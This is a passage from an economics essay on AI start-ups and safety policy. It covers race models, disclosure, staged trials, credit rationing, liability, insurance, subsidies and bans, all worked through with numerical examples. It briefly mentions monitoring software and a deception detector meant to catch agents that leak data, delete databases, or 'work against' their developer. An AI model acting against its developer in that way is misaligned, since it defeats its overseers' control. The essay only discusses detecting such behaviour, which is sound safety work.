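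A start-up also has cheaper but imperfect ways to show that its product is safe. If it builds on a larger firm's model, it can point to tests of that model, though these don't cover its own changes. It can release its model openly for outsiders to examine, but it can't withdraw the model afterwards. It can also buy insurance that pays customers when the product fails. An insurer loses money if it misjudges the company, so its willingness to provide cover gives buyers some evidence that the product is reliable.

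Giving buyers more information helps if someone independent has checked it. Buyers need to know which tests the product passed and what failures the testers found, and the company can disclose both without explaining how it trained the model. Detailed scores for general ability are more sensitive, because competitors can also use them to see how far the company has got.

### When rivals can see each other's progress

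In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of a race, the danger rises as teams learn more about their own and their rivals' capabilities, if the teams are hostile enough to one another. In *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) call this the model's most surprising result.

In one case of the model, two teams each think a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster, and their capabilities can be anywhere between 0 and 2. According to the model's equations, both teams take full precautions if neither knows any capability, including its own. The chance of disaster is 33 per cent if each team knows only its own capability, and 42 per cent if each knows both teams' capabilities.

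The last figure is higher because a team that knows it is slightly behind will cut its precautions as far as it must to win. The leader can therefore stay ahead only if its safety level is no higher than its lead. With a lead of 0.3, it sets safety at 0.3 and causes a disaster 70 per cent of the time. With a lead of 1 or more, it can be completely safe. Less hostile teams may benefit from seeing each other's capability. If enmity is 0.5 and capabilities lie between 0 and 1, doing so lowers the chance of disaster from 56 to 42 per cent.

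In this model, the team with the smallest lead always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, allow for luck in a race between two states:

chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × lead))

Each side's score is its capability minus its safety, and the lead is the difference between the two scores. The parameter m measures how strongly the lead determines who wins. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52 per cent chance of winning if m is 1, 73 per cent if it is 10 and 99 per cent if it is 50.

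When capabilities are public knowledge, states that find they are far apart compete less, but states that find they are close cut safety drastically. The more luck matters, the less a state gains from cutting safety, so the reduced competition comes to outweigh the safety cuts. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when the race is highly decisive, meaning that luck matters little.

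They expect a race to be decisive when the new technology extends an existing one, and less so when developers must search through many untried ideas. By that standard, publishing capabilities is riskiest among laboratories that are scaling up the same methods with similar amounts of computing power. A newcomer like Flapping Airplanes, which is looking for a different method, is in a less predictable contest, so knowing its rivals' position is less likely to make it reckless.

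Rivals can also start a race because they don't know how much progress the other side is making. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Albert Einstein, who said after the Second World War that he would have "done nothing for the bomb" had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

### Hidden progress and the temptation to cheat

In the models above, each side makes one choice and can't respond to the other's. Disclosure looks more useful once companies can respond. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh consider two firms that are advancing their AI only as fast as safety knowledge allows. A firm's newest system stays hidden until deployment, so either could secretly speed up.

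If safety knowledge advances at half the maximum speed of development and systems stay hidden for six months, a developer that cheats by racing ahead of safety knowledge gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival notices. The rival can then race too, but the cheat keeps its lead. Longer delays make cheating more tempting.

The delay makes no difference when the danger is low, because the firms can't sustain restraint at any delay, or when it is very high, because they always can. In between, they can sustain restraint only if the delay is shorter than some critical length. Even then they may race, so disclosure makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it.

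Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an evaluator working inside a company, such as METR, could shorten the delay. For this purpose, rivals need to know how capable the hidden system is, but not how the company built it. Anthropic's redactions to METR's October report roughly follow this division.

Faster disclosure can still backfire. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can't restart once they stop, and each suspects that the other might never stop, whatever happens. If trust is low, both firms race until disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, both may stop immediately. But if each can soon confirm that the other has stopped, it loses little by waiting for the other to stop first, so the firms may no longer stop immediately. Even faster detection can lead them to stop immediately again.

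Rivals may have little trust in a newcomer with no record, and one as secretive as SSI gives them few reasons to trust it more. Its arrival could therefore make a shared slowdown harder, even if it intends to be careful. This is an extrapolation, because both of these models have only two firms.

### Learning from the first company to release

When a company is the first to release a new kind of product, its rivals learn whether such products are safe. This is a knowledge spillover (K), and the first company bears the loss if the product fails. The invented figures below show why the two companies in Choi and colleagues' model might rush to release instead of testing first.

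A safe product earns $100 million in each of two periods, while an unsafe one costs its maker $120 million in damages before it is withdrawn. Each product has an even chance of being safe, and one period of testing would show whether it is. A company that releases alone without testing can expect to lose $10 million in the first period, but it gains a head start. If a safe rival arrives later, the company keeps 80 per cent of the market instead of 50, which is worth $30 million.

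If the two products share a design, so that both are safe or neither is, the head start pays off half the time and is worth $15 million on average. Both companies rush, although they would earn more in total by waiting. If the designs are unrelated, both products are safe only a quarter of the time, and the head start is worth $7.5 million on average. Each company then does what it expects the other to do. It releases if the other does because they would split the expected loss along with the market, and its share of the loss would be only $5 million. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by the "fear of missing out".

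Weak tests can produce the opposite problem. Suppose the products share a design that has a 60 per cent chance of being unsafe, damages are $100 million, and each company's test catches three in four unsafe products. A company with a head start keeps 60 per cent of the market. The table gives one company's expected profit over both periods, in millions of dollars.

| | Rival releases now | Rival tests first |
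|---|---|---|
| Company releases now | 10 | 4 |
| Company tests first | 16 | 7 |

Each company does better by testing first, whatever the other does. So both wait and earn 7 each, although they could have earned 10 each by releasing together. The public may still prefer the delay, because these profits leave out any harm to outsiders beyond what the companies pay in damages.

An entrant with an unusual design is less likely to cause a rush, but it also has less to learn from others. Suppose its product has an even chance of being safe, then passes a test that catches half of all unsafe products. If the design has nothing in common with the incumbent's, the product still has a 33 per cent chance of being unsafe, however well the incumbent's product has performed. If the product closely resembles (with a correlation of 0.8) one that the incumbent has released safely, the chance is only 5 per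 cent. The unusual entrant therefore needs to test for longer than an imitator.

Companies with ordinary designs also learn little about their own products from its release, which lowers K. But Choi and colleagues find that releasing two different designs yields more information in total than releasing two copies of the same one. Variety also reduces the risk that a hidden fault in one widely used design will disrupt banks, hospitals and other users at once.

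Prompt reports of accidents help most, because a company with a similar product can withdraw it before the same thing happens again. News of launch dates is more likely to speed up racing. In the example with unrelated designs, a company rushes only because it expects its rival to rush, so a believable promise from the rival to wait could slow it down.

### Testing on a few people first

Regulators may know less than a developer about its product, and they can also honestly disagree with the developer about how dangerous it is. The textbook remedy for harm to outsiders is a tax equal to the harm, which makes the company count the harm as its own cost. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) examines how such taxes work when developers are more optimistic than regulators.

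Suppose a product would bring $500 million of benefit, all of which its maker can collect. The regulator thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it will do $10 billion of harm, so it expects $1 billion of harm on average. The developer thinks the chance is 1 per cent. If the tax is due only after the harm occurs, the developer expects to pay $100 million and releases the product. A start-up could never pay $10 billion, so it would expect to pay even less.

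An upfront tax of $1 billion, equal to the harm the regulator expects, would prevent the release. But the tax works badly when the developer wants to try the product on a few people first. An optimistic developer expects the trial to go well, so it overvalues the trial and enrols too many people. Suppose it thinks the trial is worth three times what the regulator thinks, and the chance of learning anything rises with the square root of the number enrolled. In the model, the developer then enrols nine times as many people as the regulator wants. The regulator could correct the tax if it knew what the developer believed, but a developer that expected this would pretend to be pessimistic to lower its tax.

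Guerreiro and colleagues show that limiting the number of users solves this problem. The regulator allows a small trial, studies the results, and then either approves full release or orders the developer to withdraw the product. It doesn't need to know the developer's beliefs, because an optimistic developer will release the product to as many users as the limit allows. If the expected harm is small compared with the benefit, the regulator skips the trial and allows full release.

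In the example, a trial on 1 per cent of users brings $5 million of benefit and $10 million of expected harm. If the trial reliably reveals whether the product is dangerous, there is a 90 per cent chance that the regulator can then approve a product worth about $500 million. The trial is therefore worth about $445 million by the regulator's estimates, compared with nothing from a ban and a loss of $500 million from immediate release.

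Britain's financial regulator introduced limited trials of this kind, known as sandboxes, in 2015, and more than 50 regulators have since adopted them. The European Union's AI Act also provides for them. Guerreiro and colleagues cite a voluntary example in AI, Anthropic's release of its Claude Mythos model to a restricted group in April 2026 to learn about its risks before releasing it more widely.

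Limited trials work only if the product can be withdrawn. An open model can't be withdrawn once it is released, so the regulator has to decide at the start whether to allow its release. Small trials also miss rare harms. If a fault will affect one user in ten million, a trial on 100,000 people has about a 1 per cent chance of revealing it. Limiting the number of users doesn't prevent a system from causing damage inside the laboratory or escaping from it before release. Trials also delay revenue, which is hardest on a new company with little money.

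A regulator needs more information than the public does, including incident reports, full test results and enough technical detail to judge them. Developers can supply this in confidence, which keeps training methods and launch dates from rivals. If the regulator publishes its decision and the failures it found, buyers get something close to the trusted certificate in the first example. This would help careful new developers most, because they have no track record to show buyers.

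## How scarce finance changes who enters

A new company without a track record has the same trouble with investors as with buyers, because neither can check its claims about itself. But investors may also turn down a safety start-up because they understand it well. These two problems need different remedies, even though the founders are refused in both cases.

The hypothetical deception detector described earlier costs $30 million to develop. Suppose its inventors could license it to ten developers for $5 million each, and know they have a 90 per cent chance of making it work. Their expected revenue is $45 million, so the project deserves funding. But investors have heard similar promises from many teams and think only half could deliver, so they expect $25 million and refuse. A working prototype would change their minds. This is a credit friction, in which a good project can't raise money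 on terms that reflect its true prospects.

If the developers can copy the detector for free, the spillover is the obstacle instead. An investor who knew everything about the team would still refuse to fund it, and a prototype would only show the developers what to copy. The work will go ahead only if a government, a charity or the developers agree to pay for it.

### Why lenders refuse instead of charging more

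Stiglitz and Weiss (1981) showed in *Credit Rationing in Markets with Imperfect Information* why a lender who is unsure about a borrower can't always solve the problem by charging more interest. Suppose ten start-ups each want to borrow $10 million. Eight are careful and have a 90 per cent chance of earning slightly more than $13 million. The other two are gamblers with a 50 per cent chance of earning $20 million. Any start-up that fails earns nothing, and the lender can't tell the careful ones from the gamblers.

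At 30 per cent interest, all ten apply and the lender gets back about $10.7 million per loan on average. At 40 per cent, the careful start-ups would owe more than they could earn, so they drop out. The gamblers still apply because they lose nothing extra if they fail, but the lender gets back only $7 million per loan. It therefore keeps the rate at 30 per cent and turns some applicants away even if they offer to pay more, which economists call credit rationing.

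Stiglitz and Weiss add that higher interest rates change what borrowers do with the money. Interest takes a larger share of the profit from a modest success than from a large one, so higher rates give a company more reason to choose a risky project over a safe one.

Most AI start-ups sell shares instead of borrowing. A shareholder in one of the gamblers would get part of the $20 million, so risk alone deters shareholders less than lenders. Later economists showed that rationing disappears from the 1981 model if entrepreneurs sell shares. But in *A Unifying Theory of Credit and Equity Rationing*, Stiglitz (1995) found that both lenders and shareholders may ration money when entrepreneurs know more than investors about a project's risk and average return. The inventors of the detector are in a similar position, since they know their chance of success is better than it looks.

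### What small grants did for energy start-ups

The best evidence that young research companies face a credit friction comes from energy. In *Financing Innovation*, Howell (2017) studied US Department of Energy grants to small companies. Officials ranked the applicants in each competition without knowing how many would win, and a separate office then decided the number of awards. Companies just above and just below the cutoff should therefore have been similar, except that only those above it got the money, so Howell compared how the two groups fared afterwards.

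Howell's *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (2014), an earlier and fuller version of the study, reports that an early grant of $150,000 raised a company's chance of later getting venture capital from 10 to 19 per cent and its chance of earning revenue from 52 to 63 per cent. The grants helped the youngest companies most. They also helped more in newer fields such as solar and wind power than in coal and gas, and more when venture capital was scarce.

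Howell found little sign that the grants worked as a seal of approval. Investors could see who had won but not how officials had ranked the applicants. If officials were good at spotting promising companies, those they ranked higher should have done better later, but they did not. Companies seem instead to have used the money to show that their technology worked. Oscilla Power, which was trying to generate electricity from ocean waves, won a grant for tests and modelling in May 2011 and raised $1.6 million from investors that November. Its chief executive said the tests had helped but the award itself had certified nothing.

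Winners could apply later for a second grant of $1 million, which helped much less than the first. NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, in which Howell summarises her research, reports no measurable effect apart from a small one on patents. Almost 40 per cent of the first-round winners didn't apply, and a disproportionate number of these already had venture capital. The rules discouraged them, because a company could not change its business strategy or be mostly owned by investors. The result is therefore better evidence about who applied than about whether larger grants can work, but it suggests that a credit friction is worst before a company has anything to show.

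Even after winning an early grant, about four in five companies got no venture capital. If the effect held for all grants, 100 early grants would cost $15 million and lead to nine more companies with venture capital, or about $1.7 million for each. That could be good value, depending on what the extra companies do. An energy start-up's success is also an imperfect guide for safety research. If every developer copied a safety method for free, its inventor might never attract an investor, and the grant would count as a failure on Howell's main measure.

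The energy grants may have helped other inventors too. The grants didn't seem to raise patent citations, so Howell at first inferred that knowledge spillovers were limited. *Estimating Spillovers from Publicly Funded R&D* later looked for spillovers that citations miss by using differences between states' policies on matching the federal grants. It estimated that for every patent by a recipient, other inventors who benefited from the spillovers produced three more. Some projects can therefore both struggle to raise money and produce benefits for others that their developers aren't paid for. A prototype would get these projects funded without compensating the developers for all of those benefits.

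### Who gets the money in AI

Investors have given new capability laboratories far more than they have given safety suppliers. Besides the companies already described, Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, raised $2 billion in its first round in 2025. Among safety suppliers, Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, raised $50 million in 2025 and another $150 million in 2026, and Irregular raised $80 million in 2025, before its testing accidents.

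| Company | Main work | Money raised |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | Frontier laboratory | $7 billion to $8 billion in total |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Frontier laboratory | $2 billion in its first round |
| Discovery Loop | Automated research | $1.2 billion in its first round |
| Goodfire | Interpretability tools | $200 million in two rounds |
| Irregular | Security tests | $80 million |
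| Mint Security | Security for AI agents | $35 million |

Charities and governments spend sums closer to those at the bottom of the table. BlueDot, which trains people to work on AI safety, estimates that venture investors put about $190 billion into AI in 2025. It also says that Flapping Airplanes raised $180 million in a single round, an amount comparable to what some of the largest safety grantmakers give in a year. It cites no source for either figure, so they are best read as rough estimates. Britain's AI Security Institute launched an international fund for alignment research in 2025 with £15 million.

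These figures can't give a useful ratio of safety spending to capability spending. They leave out the safety research that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic fund internally, and none of the three publishes a full breakdown. Any ratio for the whole industry therefore depends on a guess about its largest part. A frontier laboratory also spends much of its money on computing power, and a company that sells tests needs far less of it, so the gap in the table would exist even if investors had funded every good safety project.

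The table makes a general shortage of credit for capability laboratories seem unlikely. Discovery Loop had no sales record when investors offered it more money than it wanted. Investors may have relied on its founders' reputations in place of a prototype, and they might still reject a less famous team with an equally good idea. How often this happens is unknown, because nobody keeps a list of good laboratories that never opened. But if it does happen, that would be an argument for helping unknown founders test their ideas, not for helping capability research in general.

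Poor information can also lead investors to spend too much. Suppose ten laboratories each want $1 billion. Two will be worth $8 billion each and the rest nothing, but investors can't tell which. The average laboratory is worth $1.6 billion, so investors fund all ten. If they could identify the two valuable ones, they would save $8 billion. The 29 neolabs that raised $23 billion, or about $800 million each, could be an example of such overspending, though it will take years to find out.

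Safety suppliers with something to sell don't seem badly short of finance either. Goodfire's second funding round was three times as large as its first, which suggests that investors can judge at least some of these companies. Because venture capital for AI is plentiful, Howell's results imply that a small grant would now do less to attract investors than it did for energy companies in years when capital was scarce. Difficulty raising money probably still holds back some very young safety companies, especially those with unknown founders. For research that nobody can sell, the main obstacle is the spillover, which more venture capital won't remove.

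### How funders steer research

The source of a company's money also affects what it studies and how much it shares. Howell and four colleagues followed researchers at 22 American universities when federal funding in their fields fell. The researchers' chance of founding a high-tech company nearly halved, while their chance of being named on a patent doubled. They also published fewer papers, with the sharpest falls in basic and widely cited work. NBER attributes these changes partly to a shift towards private funders, which often claim rights over the results, whereas federal funders usually don't.

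Safety researchers who leave a grant-funded group for a start-up may face similar pressure. They might do more research with the extra money but publish less of it, so the knowledge that others can use (K) could go up or down.

*The case for AGI safety products*, a personal post by a member of Apollo Research, argues for accepting this trade in some fields. Apollo announced at the same time that it was leaving its sponsoring charity and becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that commits itself to a public purpose. The post's best example is monitoring. Businesses will pay for software that detects when an AI agent leaks their data or deletes a database, and the same software might detect a more advanced system working against its developer. The company selling it would also see many real failures that it could learn from.

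The post also predicts that safety research will need much more computing power as AI takes over parts of it. Its author thinks an organisation could usefully spend $10 million to $100 million on this computing power in 2026 or 2027, and that venture investors would provide such sums faster than charities.

The argument depends on whether developers learn anything about far more capable systems by fixing today's products. The author thinks they do, because he expects those systems to be larger versions of current ones, and says that anyone who disagrees should reject the whole argument. He also names several ways customers could draw a safety company away from safety work. A developer that buys safety tests may also ask for tests of general ability or for training exercises that make its models more capable, and may pay more for them. A monitoring company may find that big businesses buy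 more than AI laboratories do, and end up solving problems that have little to do with catastrophe. In each case, the founders can tell themselves that the extra income will pay for more safety work later.

Charitable funding can also distort which groups survive. BlueDot points out that a non-profit can last for years by persuading grantmakers of its theory, even if nobody uses its work. Sales would expose this problem in a tool meant for customers. But they are a poor test of research that mostly benefits outsiders, because customers would ignore it even if it worked. The Apollo post accepts this for theoretical research and most governance work, which it would leave to non-profits and governments.

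Founders often have to choose a legal form before they know whether anyone will pay for their work. The post suggests that funders could support a team for six months, then treat the money as an investment in a new company if the team found a product, or as a donation if it didn't. Teams whose research can't be sold could then continue it without presenting themselves as businesses.

### Why a company with little to lose takes less care

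Scarce finance also makes some of the companies that do enter more dangerous. A hypothetical company has assets of $0.5 billion and a 1 per cent chance of causing $20 billion of harm. A precaution that costs $50 million would cut the chance to 0.2 per cent. This would spare society $160 million of expected harm (0.8 per cent of $20 billion), so the precaution is worth its cost. But the company can't pay more than it owns, so the precaution would spare its owners only $4 million (0.8 per cent of $0.5 billion), and they won't buy it.

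Economists call such a company judgment-proof, because no court can make it pay in full. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that the company takes too little care and may also enter a business that it ought to avoid. If the invented company expects $100 million of profit, it will enter without the precaution, because it expects to pay only $5 million in damages for an expected $200 million of harm.

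The company would need assets of $6.25 billion for the precaution to pay for itself. One with $1.2 billion, the amount Discovery Loop raised, would save less than $10 million by taking it. The liability rule also makes some difference. Under strict liability, a company pays for any accident it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take proper care, so the precaution would free it from liability. The company would then need only $5 billion in assets for the precaution to be worth buying. Negligence gives the stronger incentive, as Shavell found, but the precaution would still cost a company with $0.5 billion more than it saved.

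Trout asked which AI developers a $20 billion bill would have bankrupted in mid-2025. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could have paid it. Start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere could not, and for OpenAI and Anthropic it depended on whether investors would put in more money after a disaster. OpenAI and Anthropic have grown much larger since, but most of today's entrants still could not pay such a bill. The same is true of a safety-first laboratory, whose founders may take precautions against a disaster out of conviction but have almost no financial reason to.

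### Compulsory insurance and its limits

A judgment-proof company has little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. Full cover for the hypothetical company would cost at least $200 million, which is the harm it can expect to cause. That would save its owners only $5 million in expected damages, and the rest would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. A government that wants such companies insured therefore has to require it.

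If the insurer can check whether the company has taken the precaution, it can charge a premium of $200 million without the precaution and $40 million with it, ignoring the insurer's own costs and profit. The company will then spend $50 million on the precaution to save $160 million in premiums. It still earns $10 million from a business that brings in $100 million, and society gains $10 million instead of losing $100 million.

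Compulsory insurance can make matters worse if the insurer can't check whether a company takes precautions. The premium is then the same whatever the company does, and the insurer pays for any accident, so the company loses even its $4 million incentive to be careful. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that a government may do better to require companies to hold a minimum amount of assets, which keeps their own money at stake without anyone having to inspect them. In the example, however, the minimum would have to be $6.25 billion to make the precaution worthwhile, and that would keep out nearly every new developer.

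Requiring insurance can also exclude companies that ought to enter. A start-up with $35 million could not pay $90 million in advance for the precaution and the insurance premium, even if it would earn $100 million afterwards. It would have to borrow, and a lender that couldn't assess the company might refuse. For this reason, among others, Shavell concludes that the best requirement may be for less than full cover.

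Trout reports strong evidence from environmental accidents that companies take less care when they can't pay for the damage, and that compulsory insurance can help. Frontier AI would be much harder to insure. Existing policies almost always exclude acts of war and failures of critical infrastructure, and their limits are far below the cost of a catastrophe. Trout thinks commercial insurers could cover one company for about $20 billion at most, which is 2 per cent of the trillion-dollar accident used in earlier examples. If a precaution cut the chance of that accident from 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent, it would save society an expected $8 billion but lower the premium by only $160 million.

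Insurers also have a reason to fund safety research, because they profit when it prevents claims. American car insurers jointly paid for a research institute that develops safety technology and rates how well cars protect people in crashes. Three large insurers can organise this far more easily than hundreds of millions of drivers can. Trout proposes a joint research programme for AI developers that would work the same way. An insurer that covered all ten developers could pay for the deception detector by adding $3 million to each one's premium.

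Trout favours one specialised insurer for a few major developers, preferably a mutual that they own together, because rival insurers might cut their prices to win customers and spend too little on research or inspections. He would not let a developer meet the requirement with an insurer that it alone owns, because the risk would then stay inside the company.

A mutual of that kind could be bad for entrants because its owners would be the incumbents, who could overcharge a new rival, reject it or demand to see how it trains its models. They would sometimes have a legitimate reason to charge more, since the risk of a company with no history is harder to judge. A regulator would need to see the mutual's risk estimates for both the newcomer and its existing members to tell a fair premium from an attempt to keep out competition.

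## When to subsidise entry and when to restrict it

Liability and compulsory insurance change how a new developer behaves, but a government can also influence whether the company opens at all, by subsidising or forbidding it. It makes sense to subsidise a company that would do more good than harm but would not open without help, and to forbid one that would do more harm than good under any milder rule.

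### Helping one developer in a race

Cheap computing power for a safety-minded laboratory looks like an obvious way to make AI safer. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, found that it can do the opposite. In their model, each developer buys computing power and splits it between performance and safety:

performance = B × (compute for performance)^β

safety = A × (compute for safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

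A developer's chance of winning the race is its share of all developers' total performance. Its safety is the odds that it avoids a disaster, so a safety of 4 means a four-in-five chance of avoiding one. A and B measure how productive the developer is, and α and β measure how quickly its results grow with computing power. The trade-off parameter θ measures how much safety the developer loses when its system becomes more powerful.

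Doubling both kinds of computing power multiplies a developer's safety by 2^(α − θβ). If α and β are both 0.5, that factor is 1.19 when θ is 0.5 and 0.84 when θ is 1.5. A developer with an 80 per cent chance of avoiding disaster would rise to about 83 per cent with the weaker trade-off and fall to about 77 per cent with the stronger one. Making computing power cheaper for everyone therefore improves safety only if θ is below α ÷ β, which is 1 here. Nobody has measured θ for frontier AI, though Jensen and colleagues think a substantial trade-off is more likely than a small one.

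A subsidy for a single developer also changes what its rivals do. If one developer believes safety is very hard to achieve and its rival believes it is trivially easy, helping the worried developer is usually better for safety than helping its rival. This result holds only if the winner of the race is the only developer that can cause a disaster. Helping a developer that is only slightly more cautious than its rivals often lowers safety.

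Which developer to subsidise also depends on how caution is defined. When Jensen and colleagues also defined it by how bad a developer expects a disaster to be, they found that a subsidy often does more good if it goes to the less cautious developer. Subsidising the cautious developer pushes its rival to cut corners to keep up. The cautious developer is less likely to cut corners when its rival is subsidised, and the rival can put more into safety once it is ahead.

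When the trade-off is strong, helping a less productive developer catch up is a poor use of money, because evenly matched developers cut corners on safety. New laboratories usually start behind, which is a reason against subsidising their entry. In one example with a very strong trade-off, the best policy is to give no subsidies at all.

An enormous subsidy to one developer always works in the model, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can afford to be careful. In practice, the government would have to outspend the investors behind Google and OpenAI, and would leave one company with great power.

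In the model, no developer can enter or leave the race. It therefore offers some evidence about what happens when a government funds a laboratory that is already racing, but not about whether another should start. Jensen and colleagues also tested their claims numerically at many chosen settings rather than proving them. The results are a reason for caution about funding a company like SSI, but they have little bearing on a company like Goodfire, which isn't in the race.

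### What a grant programme has to achieve

When a government subsidises companies outside the race, the main danger is paying for work that would have happened anyway. Suppose it gives ten safety start-ups $5 million each. Six would have found the money elsewhere, and four would not have done the work without the grant. Economists call the share of funded work that depends on the subsidy "additionality", and here it is 40 per cent.

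Each additional project is worth $15 million to society, or $60 million for all four. The four projects use $20 million of staff time and computing power that could have produced something else. Taxes also discourage some useful work and investment, so public money costs society more than the sum raised. If the extra cost is 30 per cent, it comes to $15 million on a budget of $50 million. The net gain, in millions of dollars, is

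60 − 20 − 15 = 25

The $30 million that went to the other six companies doesn't appear in the calculation because it only moves from taxpayers to shareholders. If those shareholders live abroad, the government may prefer to count it as a loss, in which case the programme loses $5 million.

If only one project is additional, society gains $15 million, uses up $5 million and still bears the $15 million tax cost, so it loses $5 million. In general, if a is the additionality, each additional project must be worth at least

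1 + 0.3 ÷ a

times its grant. That is 1.75 times if 40 per cent of the projects are additional, and 4 times if 10 per cent are. In Howell's study, 100 early energy grants led to about nine more companies with venture capital. On that crude measure of additionality, each of the nine would have to be worth 4.3 times its grant.

Discovery Loop turned investors away, so a grant to help it open would have had an additionality of about zero. The small safety laboratory in case 1 would pass easily. Its entry is worth $40 million to society, and raising the $20 million it needs to open through taxation would add a cost of $6 million, leaving a gain of $34 million.

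The sum is too generous if the researchers would otherwise have done safety work elsewhere, because their salaries don't reflect what that work was worth to the public. Officials can learn how much their funding adds by repeating Howell's comparison of applicants just above and below the cutoff. A lottery among applicants of similar quality would measure this even better.

### Choosing the form of support

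Grants provide money before a project produces results, so they suit young teams without a prototype and research that nobody can sell. Britain's £15 million alignment fund is a current example. But officials have to pick projects whose prospects they can't judge well.

**Prizes** pay only for success, so someone has to finance the work first. The deception detector costs $30 million to develop. Its inventors know they have a 90 per cent chance of success, so a prize of about $33 million would be enough if they could fund the work themselves. Outside investors who put the chance at 50 per cent would need $60 million. A prize also needs a clear test of success, and a safety score that rises with general capability would reward capability research.

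Arbel suggests a presidential medal for safety research, with winners required to publish some of their safety practices or tools. He cites the Baldrige Award, an American honour for well-run organisations that carries no cash. An analysis commissioned by the agency that runs it estimated the award's benefits at about 820 times its costs. Arbel also notes that workplaces in a federal safety recognition programme have injury rates about half those of their industries. But safe workplaces are more likely to apply, so this comparison doesn't show how much the recognition achieved.

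Tax credits mainly influence companies that already have money. Arbel's model is the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave drug companies a tax credit for research on rare diseases. They could already afford this research, but the credit made them more willing to do it. A credit might also change decisions like OpenAI's, which Arbel says promised its safety team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured but left it with 1 to 2 per cent.

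A start-up without profits gains less from a tax credit, though American law already lets small young companies use up to $500,000 a year of research credit against payroll taxes. The harder problem is deciding what counts as safety research. Arbel proposes audits, and doubts that companies would go to much trouble to disguise capability research for a modest subsidy. But they wouldn't need to disguise work such as RLHF, which is both safety and capability research. They could claim the subsidy for work they were already doing, and it would then lead to little additional safety research.

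**Computing power** helps safety researchers who need to experiment on large models. The European Union's AI Factories programme gives start-ups and researchers access to public supercomputers. The same machines can train a more capable model, so the government has to check how recipients use them. Jensen and colleagues suggest studying contracts in which a developer commits to a level of safety in return for cheaper computing power.

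Paying part of a start-up's bill for another company's model is riskier, because the seller can respond. Xu and colleagues find that a small subsidy can benefit everyone in the market, but it can also lead the seller to raise its fee by more than the subsidy and share less information. For example, if the government pays 20 cents towards a $1 fee and the seller raises the fee to $1.25, the start-up pays $1.05. With less information, the start-up also finds the model harder to adapt, and society is worse off even before counting the cost to taxpayers.

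**Purchase contracts** give a new company both revenue and a customer who can vouch for it. The American government used such contracts to speed up COVID-19 vaccine development. Arbel proposes that companies with a good safety record get priority in government purchasing, faster security clearances and access to government data for safety research. A government that needs to monitor its own AI agents could start by buying monitoring software from a safety supplier. However, the supplier may end up working on the government's everyday problems instead of catastrophic ones.

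Attaching conditions can make any of these subsidies more useful. A company that takes public money for safety research should normally publish what it finds, apart from details that would help attackers. The grant then has to cover most of the cost, because the company can't sell findings it has published. Alternatively, the company could patent the method and license it to everyone at a modest price, as Arbel suggests. There is less reason to require publication of capability findings, which can help careless developers as much as careful ones.

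Requiring every developer to share everything could also backfire. Xu and colleagues describe an incumbent that charges little because it hopes to keep a customer for years. If a law forces it to share so much that the customer will leave anyway, the incumbent charges more while it can. The higher fee can outweigh the benefit of the extra information.

### When a ban pays for itself

A government that considers a ban can start with a simple break-even test:

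added risk that justifies a ban = value of entry ÷ cost of a catastrophe

A ban on entry is justified only if entry would raise the chance of catastrophe by more than the value of entry divided by the cost of a catastrophe. The value of entry here is the company's profit plus all its spillovers except public risk. If entry is worth $10 billion and a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, the limit is 0.01 percentage points, such as a rise from 5 to 5.01 per cent. Someone who gives great weight to future generations would put the cost of human extinction far above $100 trillion, which would lower the limit.

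Nobody can measure a change that small, and the race models' estimates are far from the limit. A sixth team adds about three percentage points in the simplest version of Armstrong's model, which is 300 times the limit, while a fifth laboratory adds nothing in the main version of Gan's. The result of the test therefore depends almost entirely on which account of competition is right, and more precise estimates of the value of entry would rarely change it.

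The same arithmetic can also favour entry. A safety laboratory that lowered the chance of catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points would be worth $10 billion to society, more than SSI has raised. Because the potential loss is so large, a confident official could use the test to defend almost any ban or subsidy. The test is more useful for comparing policies that act on the same risk.

Suppose entry would bring $10 billion in benefits but add 0.02 percentage points to the risk, or $20 billion of expected harm. Society would lose $10 billion overall, so a ban is better than doing nothing. But suppose testing before release would cost $1 billion and remove three quarters of the added risk, leaving $5 billion of expected harm. Entry would then be worth $4 billion to society (10 − 1 − 5), so requiring testing is better than a ban. A ban is the best choice only if milder rules would still leave more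 harm than benefit, perhaps because the company can't or won't control its systems.

Wrongly restricting entry and wrongly subsidising it also cause different harms. Jensen and colleagues cite a study by Han and others which found that taxes on unsafe development and subsidies for safe development can both reduce risk, but that only taxes risk suppressing innovation too much. A government that isn't sure which companies are dangerous therefore has some reason to try subsidies first. But if it waits too long to restrict a dangerous company, the company may cause an accident that can't be undone.

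### Licences, compute limits, mergers and rules on pace

**A licence** requires a company to get permission before it trains or releases a powerful model. Officials can check the company's actual safeguards and admit a newcomer that is careful. But they need enough expertise to judge those safeguards, and they may be too strict because the public will blame them for an accident but not for a useful product that never appeared.

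American companies already go through something similar voluntarily. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes a framework that the White House presented to leading developers in August. Developers can give the government a new model for up to 30 days before release. Because the government has not published the framework, outsiders don't know which models it covers or which "trusted partners" get early access, and a careful newcomer can't prepare to meet its standards.

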